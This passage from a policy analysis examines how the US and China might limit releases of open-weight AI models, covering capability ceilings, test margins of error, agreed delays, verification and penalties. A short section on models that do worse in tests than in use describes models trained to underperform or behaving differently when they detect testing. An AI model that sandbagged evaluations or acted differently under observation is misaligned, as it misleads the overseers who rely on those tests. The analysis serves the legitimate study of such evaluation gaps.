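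### Who judges and which abilities count

Under the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could decide for itself whether its closed model was weaker than the best open one. It could rely on guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask the bureau to decide. Self-classification is quick, but the exporter has an interest in the result.

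A parity ceiling also gives American companies an interest in the score of the best Chinese open model, because the higher an American agency rates it, the more they are allowed to publish. Other laboratories can repeat the agency's tests on the Chinese model because its weights are public, but an unreleased American model's score is harder to check. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that government testers can examine a model before its release if the developer cooperates.

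Whether a model exceeds the threshold can depend on the choice of tests. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance had been the threshold, Amazon's Ergo would have been above it on Amazon's own programming tasks and below it on most public tests.

The Diffusion Rule's combination of widely used benchmarks would have measured general ability, which can be a poor guide to danger. Kimi K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's general index but was far behind the strongest closed models at writing exploits. A ceiling based on the general index, with a few points of tolerance, could have let an American company publish a model much better at hacking than Kimi K3.

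Separate ceilings for cyberattack, biology and other dangers would avoid this error, but they don't account for combinations of abilities. Suppose one Chinese model is the best public model for cyberattack and another is the best for biology. An American company could then publish a single model that matched both, even though no public model had yet combined those abilities. Where an attacker needs several skills at once, the new model could add more harm than one would expect from its separate scores.

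### Margins of error

Kimi K3's score of 32% on ExploitBench is based on only 41 software flaws. The test gives partial credit, but treating each flaw as a separate pass-or-fail trial gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty. If the true success rate were 32%, chance alone would often move the score by up to 14 percentage points in either direction.

A rule has to specify who bears this uncertainty. It could require a developer to show that its model is no stronger than the rival's, or it could allow publication unless tests show that the model is stronger. The table gives the highest score each version would allow, using the usual 95% standard and treating the rival's 32% as exact.

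| Number of flaws in the test | Developer must show the model is no stronger | Allowed unless shown to be stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | About 20% | About 47% |
| 400 | About 28% | About 37% |

With the smaller test, the stricter rule would limit American companies to publishing models well below the Chinese level, and they would lose part of the adoption gain. The looser rule would let them publish much stronger ones. A larger test narrows the range, but writing hard, realistic test problems takes a lot of expert work.

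The looser rule could also let the public level climb even if both countries followed it. Suppose the tests cannot detect a difference of 3 points or less. China publishes a model at 100, an American company publishes one at 103, and a Chinese company replies with 106. After ten such steps the level is 130, although no model tested as stronger than the rival's latest when it was published. Comparing every new model with the same older one, instead of with the latest release, would prevent this.

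### Models that do worse in tests than in use

A model can score below its real ability if testers give it poor instructions or too little time, or if its developer trained it to do badly on the relevant questions. It may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

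Underestimating a model always makes a fixed threshold too lenient, but the effect on a parity ceiling depends on which model testers underestimate. If they underestimate the Chinese model, the ceiling is too low, and American companies lose some users but the danger doesn't increase. If they underestimate the American model, its developer may release something stronger than the rule was meant to allow. For example, if testers correctly score the Chinese model at 50% but always score the American model 10 points too low, an American model that can solve 60% of the tasks will appear to be at parity. American developers would have good reason to help testers get the most out of Chinese models but less reason to do the same with their own, so an independent agency should put equal effort into testing both.

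### Fine-tuning after release

A model's score on the day of release is also a poor guide to what it can do a year later, because outsiders can fine-tune it or build better software around it. Moonshot trained an unpublished version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the cyberattack material left out of the open release, and that version was better at exploiting software flaws. An attacker with suitable data might be able to close some of that gap.

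Testers could allow for this by fine-tuning a model before they measure it, but they would have to decide how much effort to assume. The 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training that the Diffusion Rule allowed would be far beyond most criminal groups, while a few hours on rented computers would be too little to represent a hostile state. A reasonable test would use a budget that a well-funded criminal group could afford and data that it could plausibly collect.

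With a fixed threshold, the government could set the limit below the level it considers dangerous, to leave room for improvements outsiders make after release. A parity ceiling needs less room, because outsiders also improve the Chinese model that sets the level. But the two models may not improve equally. A model that was only trained to refuse requests about cyberattacks may regain nearly all of its ability after a little fine-tuning, while one trained without the relevant material needs more. Testers should therefore fine-tune both models before comparing them.

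## Reciprocal promises, agreed delays and checking compliance

During 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about incidents. None of their published statements appears to limit or even mention the release of open weights. Several writers outside government have proposed going further, with ideas ranging from shared safety tests to an agreed delay before publication.

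### Three summits in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the first meeting, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments might discuss attacks by non-state groups using powerful open-source tools (cited in Geopolitechs, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*). Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep such groups from obtaining AI models. His remark is probably the closest either government has come to discussing open weights after a summit. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that the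 two sides signed nothing on AI in May.

In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) still listed open-source risks among the topics for September, but they don't appear in the results. One of the eight items on the Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI. It sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, schedules a session for November, and promises a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published nearly the same text but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House text doesn't define an incident. Neither government therefore has a clear duty to warn the other that one of its companies is about to publish a dangerous model. Michael Kratsios, Trump's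 science adviser, added that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).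 A week later, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Neither government seems to have published any results from the dialogue session planned for November.

Geopolitechs notes that the Chernobyl disaster led to international rules for reporting nuclear accidents. Those rules didn't limit how many reactors a country could build, and the AI incident channel doesn't limit model releases either. It could still be useful after a release, for example if American investigators found a gang using a Chinese open-weight model to attack hospitals in both countries.

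### A working group and shared tests

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, want the two governments to begin with a technical working group. Policy specialists and engineers from both countries would meet regularly, with advice from the leading developers, to compare their main concerns and the methods each side uses. If that went well, they could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later agree on limits for both open and closed models.

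Loke and Casper think open weights are a good place to start because researchers anywhere can inspect a published model, so neither country has to rely on the other's claims. Both countries already test open models. China's internet regulator urged developers in 2025 to assess their open models' security flaws more carefully, and a government-linked think tank tested 15 open programming models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI tests Chinese models against American ones.

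American and Chinese engineers already draft AI standards together in a joint committee of two international standards organisations. A student essay from China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), suggests they could also agree there on how to measure dangerous abilities. The essay cites commercial aviation as a precedent, where technicians agreed on methods of measurement before governments decided how to act on the results. However, international standards usually take years to write, and new models appear every few months.

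Shared tests would reduce arguments over whether a release broke a promise. They would not remove the temptation to publish, because two governments can agree on how dangerous a model is and still each have an incentive to release it. But the tests could change a government's estimate of the harm, and so whether it thinks an agreement is worthwhile. Beijing seems to see current models as a deadlock, in which it would rather both sides release than both hold back. If its own testers, using methods it helped to design, found that a new model was much more dangerous, that would probably do more to change its view than an American warning would.

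### Certification by hosting platforms

*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a more demanding plan. A neutral technical body would write standards covering the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. Approved auditors would test every model, open or closed, and certify those that passed. To enforce this for open models, the United States would require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign model was certified before hosting it. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one.

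A company refused by Hugging Face could still put the files on its own website, where a skilled attacker would find them. But most developers use the large platforms, so the company would lose much of its adoption gain. Because people all over the world download from Hugging Face, a refusal there would reduce that gain more than a ban on American businesses using the model would, perhaps enough to make publishing unilaterally a losing choice. Casual attackers, who mostly use whatever is easiest to find, would also have more trouble getting the model.

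The platforms might lose influence over time, because Alibaba runs a rival download site, ModelScope, and a strong enough Chinese model available only there would draw foreign developers to it. MacCarthy also wants the same tests for all models, but the check at the platform would apply only to foreign ones, so Chinese companies would have good reason to call it a trade barrier.

### Parallel statements

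In a Brookings article, MacCarthy and Schonander expect much less of the official talks. They want the two governments to take "parallel" steps, meaning that neither tests or withholds models only because the other does. Their example is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country wanted that control for its own reasons, so the two sides had to negotiate only when and where to announce it.

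They also advise Washington against using the talks to push China to restrict its open models. Beijing would take this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and the United States promotes open models itself. The talks could instead cover how to make open models safer, for example by developing safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

Parallel statements are enough when each side would hold back regardless of what the other did, as with nuclear decisions. They achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side still gains by publishing its model weights.

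The value of a promise is harder to judge in an assurance game. At a harm of 6, a state holds back if it is more than about 56% sure that its rival will too, and a public statement might supply some of that confidence. But the statement is weaker evidence than a driver's announcement that she will keep left, because she would endanger herself by then driving on the right. A state that secretly intends to publish benefits if its promise persuades the rival to withhold, because its payoff is then −2 instead of −5.5. The rival knows this and should discount the promise, unless the promising state has also taken a step that hurts its own interests, such as passing a law that its companies dislike.

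### An agreed delay

China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written a month before the Beijing summit, proposes a defensive catch-up period. If a new model crossed a defined capability threshold above the current state of the art, its developer would delay its wide release so that defenders could first use it to find and fix weaknesses. Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model overtook America's.

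This promise does not cover the open-weight release most likely to cut a catch-up period short, which is a Chinese model that only matches the American one. Under the essay's terms, China could publish that model at any time because it would not have overtaken the American model. To protect defenders, the promise would have to cover every model above the threshold until the period ended, whichever country reached the threshold first.

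Commey's formula for a defender-first window gives an estimate of the possible benefit. As an illustration, suppose defenders deploy repairs at a rate of 2.5 a year, or after about five months on average. Without a Chinese promise, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, or after six months on average. That is the faster end of the six to twelve months that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected Chinese and open-source developers to need to match Mythos. If both countries wait, attackers can still steal or copy a model but can't download one from the rival, so their rate falls to 0.95 a year.

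| Length of the delay | Chance defenders finish first if the rival publishes | Chance if both countries wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 38% | 42% |
| 6 months | 50% | 60% |
| 1 year | 55% | 70% |
| No end | 56% | 72% |

For example, the one-year figure without a promise is 2.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 0.55. With a promise, it is 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45)), or about 0.70.

The rival's promise therefore adds four percentage points to the benefit of a three-month delay but 15 to that of a one-year delay. A government gains little by waiting longer than six months without the promise, since many attackers will have found a substitute by then, but the second six months add ten points with it. The promise is most useful when the delay is long, which is also when companies will complain most about the delay and a government will be most tempted to break its promise.

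These figures probably understate how often a rival publishes. Cutting the rate from 2 to 0.95 a year implies that the rival accounted for 1.05 releases a year, or one comparable model every 11 months, but the usual lag in the cyber tests was four to seven months. If the rival took six months on average, the total rate without a promise would be 2.95 a year. A one-year delay would then succeed only 46% of the time without the promise, and the promise would raise that by 24 percentage points.

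The formula also treats a rival's release as equally likely in the first week and in the fiftieth, though training a comparable model takes time. If the rival always took exactly six months, defenders would have a 60% chance even without a promise, the same as if both countries observed a six-month delay. With a one-year delay, the promise would then add ten percentage points to their chance. A gain of ten to about 25 points seems plausible. That would help, but it would leave a substantial chance of failure, and a government could get a similar gain by helping defenders install repairs faster.

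### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic has already delayed a release without a promise from anyone in return. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Selected organisations could use the model through Project Glasswing, which by July included 150 organisations in 15 countries. Geopolitechs reports that most of the flaws the model had found by early May were still unrepaired, or within the period when finders keep a flaw secret so the software's maker can fix it.

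Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5, a version with safeguards, on general sale. In the illustrative example, a nine-week delay succeeds 30% of the time if the rival publishes and 33% if it waits, so Anthropic gave up little by acting without a Chinese promise, at least for that first period. The delay lasted longer for the most dangerous abilities, because Fable 5's safeguards block sensitive questions about cyberattacks and biology.

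Waiting was also easier for Anthropic, which had other models to sell in the meantime, than it would be for a Chinese developer of open models. A company such as Moonshot, which has had to turn away subscribers for lack of computing power, cannot easily make up for a delayed release by selling more access.

No Chinese organisation belongs to Project Glasswing, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Chinese users still benefit when international software companies fix their products, but China has been replacing foreign software with its own, and nobody in Glasswing was checking the Chinese replacements. From Beijing's point of view, the restricted release offered little reassurance, because it left a powerful hacking tool in American hands and kept it from Chinese defenders. China Books Review warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason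 it has to sabotage the leader.

The essay suggests that, in exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to check the code of an agreed group of Chinese companies on which the economy depends, with a limit on use of the model. This would at least give China a reason to want the delay. The trade looks unlikely, though, because Chinese companies would have to show their code to an American company, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington. In July, even defenders in allied countries could not use the newer Mythos 5.

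### What each side can check

A promise not to publish is unusually easy to monitor in one respect, because the rival government can download and test any widely released model without inspectors or permission. Testing the model's dangerous abilities well enough to decide whether it exceeded an agreed threshold might take days or weeks.

By the time a government finds a dangerous model on Hugging Face, attackers have the files too, so the government can respond to the harm but no longer prevent it. Weapons inspectors, by contrast, can find a banned missile under construction and raise the alarm before anyone fires it. Checking for published models therefore protects people only if the expected response deters the release.

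Nobody outside a company can see what it is withholding. If Chinese companies publish nothing above the threshold for a year, they may be keeping a promise, they may have built nothing that strong, or they may be keeping their best models closed to make money, as Alibaba perhaps was with Qwen4-Max. If the United States had made concessions in return for Chinese restraint, it could not tell which explanation was true.

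Joint testing before release would solve both problems, but it would require more trust than the two countries have. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint tests would let American spies collect information about Chinese AI companies. They would probably refuse any inspection of weights, code or training data, but a bare promise would be hard to verify. Their fear has some basis, since former American officials have recommended the talks partly because they offer insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

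For an agreed delay, some of this could be checked without inspection. At the start of the period, a developer could announce that it had a model above the threshold and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that anyone with the files can compute but that reveals nothing about them. When the developer released the weights, others could compute the fingerprint again to confirm that the files had existed, unchanged, since the start. They could also rerun the tests the developer had reported. This would prove that the developer waited, but not that any defenders had used the model in the meantime. If a developer published a model without first announcing it, others would learn of the violation only from the release.

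Weights can also leak anonymously. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. If weights above the threshold appeared this way, each government could blame a thief, a careless employee or the other side. A state has little commercial reason to arrange such a leak, because it would suffer the harm without earning much of the adoption gain. But it might leak weights stolen from its rival to destroy the rival's lead. Accidental leaks are more likely, and an agreement that treated every leak as a deliberate breach would soon collapse. A catch-up period would be safer if defenders used the model through the developer's servers, as Glasswing's partners do, without receiving the weights.

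### Penalties that would still be credible

In the release game with a harm of 3, a state that publishes alone gains 1 compared with withholding. To deter this, the rest of an agreement has to impose a penalty greater than 1, which can still be less than the damage the release does. If the rival could correctly attribute a breach only half the time, as with a leak, the penalty would have to exceed 2, and it would sometimes fall on a state that had done nothing.

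Publishing a comparable model in return is the most obvious penalty and a credible one, but it adds to the harm both countries suffer. A government would rather punish the other side without releasing another dangerous model.

Each country could threaten to withdraw trade concessions if the other broke its promise on open models. In September the two countries arranged a reciprocal tariff reduction covering 30 billion dollars, and either could suspend its part. Tariffs also raise costs for the country that imposes them, so the threat is credible only if the amount at stake is modest. The two governments would also need a place to negotiate the link between trade and AI. The trade boards they created in May appear to leave AI outside their scope, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose offering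 chips in exchange for limits on open models.

Tighter American controls on chips would hurt Chinese developers more directly. But a penalty deters only if the other side can avoid it by behaving well. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Washington tightened its curbs on AI chips again around the time of the Shenzhen summit. If Beijing expects more controls whether or not it restrains its companies, the threat gives it no reason to restrain them.

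Withdrawing a benefit that the agreement provides would work better. If Chinese companies were receiving fixes found with a restricted American model, the United States could stop supplying them after a breach while losing almost nothing. The threat would be strongest just after a new model appeared, when the fixes were most valuable. However, neither government currently provides the other with such a benefit.

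### Whether each government can bind its own developers

A government can promise restraint only if it can stop its own companies from publishing model weights. The China Focus essay counts perhaps two dozen organisations with the most advanced models across both countries, few enough for officials to summon each chief executive. That group is much smaller than the group of exporters that have found ways around tariffs, though it grows as older training methods spread.

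In the United States, free-speech law is an obstacle. The First Amendment protects publication, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that it covers source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas, though the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A court might protect weights less than source code, because nobody can read weights as an explanation of anything, but the question appears unsettled.

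An agreed delay could be particularly vulnerable to a legal challenge. When the government requires permission to publish, courts have generally insisted on a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A company that had to wait a year could argue that the delay was unconstitutional. The US government might avoid the problem by making restraint a condition of benefits such as federal contracts, although courts limit such conditions too.

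Export controls give the government faster powers. It used them in its June order against Anthropic, which required a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). MacCarthy calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Publishing weights would make them available to every foreigner at once, so a similar order might stop a company from doing so. The government would have to issue the order before the release, because American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public.

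Khawam argues that after a model's weights are published, export controls can still work only at chokepoints. These include the advanced chips needed to train and run large models, and the companies that rent out computing power, which can see who is running what. Controls there could slow a criminal group that needs a lot of rented hardware, but they would not stop someone from running a smaller model on their own computer.

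Beijing faces fewer legal obstacles. It already reviews models before launch to control their output, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt that system to safety. Its draft export rules would also require a licence for open-source release, which officials now intend to grant automatically. But outsiders cannot easily tell what Beijing has decided. In July MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, whereas the October draft moved towards allowing open release.

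The two governments' unequal power over their companies could cause misunderstandings. Because Beijing can stop almost any release, Washington would tend to treat every dangerous Chinese release as a deliberate breach. If an American company published against its government's wishes and won in court, Beijing might not believe that Washington had tried to prevent it. An agreement could deal with this by requiring each government to act against a company within a set number of days, for instance by making hosting platforms remove the files. A company's release would then put its government in breach only if the government failed to respond.

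Many Chinese observers also doubt that American promises last. Geopolitechs reports their concern that Congress or a later president could undo an agreement, or use what China had disclosed under it as evidence against China. A one-year agreement would reduce this risk, since neither side would have to rely on the outcome of the other's next election, and it would still cover two or more generations of models. Both sides would need to expect a renewal, however, because otherwise each would have more reason to break its promise as the end date approached.

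### Safety standards as a trade weapon

Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for the AI talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They point to the partnerships China made with 28 countries at the Shanghai AI conference in July, and expect the United States to tighten its controls despite the talks. Some Chinese observers quoted by Geopolitechs say America has long sought guardrails when its technological lead is small and relied on pressure when it is large.

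They can point to American conduct. MacCarthy reports that the State Department has told embassies around the world to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. He thinks some officials may want to protect American AI companies the way tariffs protect American carmakers from Chinese electric vehicles. Loke and Casper, who support cooperation, also warn that both sides will be tempted to use safety standards against each other.

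Careful design could make this harder. A standard could name specific abilities, such as writing working exploits for widely used software, and leave out vague grounds such as national security. Both countries could publish the tests in advance and run them on any open-weight model, so a biased result would soon be exposed. If the threshold were high enough to affect only a few models, Chinese companies could keep publishing the small ones that account for most downloads.

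Even then, the objection has some force. American companies already keep their strongest models closed, so a limit on publication that applied equally to both countries would restrict mainly Chinese companies, and Beijing would reasonably want something in return. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer to keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the safety talks. This should help the experts do their work, but it also leaves the two governments with nothing to exchange in those talks, so any real limit on releases would probably have to come from a separate negotiation.

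### Bargaining before parity

China Books Review argues that serious governance talks will have to wait until Beijing has abilities comparable to America's. The essay compares China to the Soviet Union, which would not accept limits that locked in an American lead. Geopolitechs similarly reports that many Chinese analysts suspect safety proposals are meant to slow their country down.

This objection applies less to limits on releasing models than to limits on developing them, because a country that withholds its strongest models can keep improving them and try to catch up. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also came when China was behind the United States in both AI and nuclear warheads, though it required very little of either country.

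The United States, moreover, trails in open-weight models. Hedlin's argument that Washington should first build up its own open models is the parity objection made from the American side. If each country waits until it has caught up where it is weaker, they may not negotiate until somebody has published a model with the abilities of Mythos, which neither could then withdraw.

A promise that applies only above a high threshold avoids part of the difficulty. Beijing could make it now and give up nothing until a Chinese model reached that level, as the reciprocal commitment in the China Books Review essay would allow. But when a government gives up nothing by making a promise, the promise is weak evidence that the government will keep it. It would be tested only when a Chinese company had such a model ready to publish, and by then Beijing would have the most to gain from letting the release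 go ahead.
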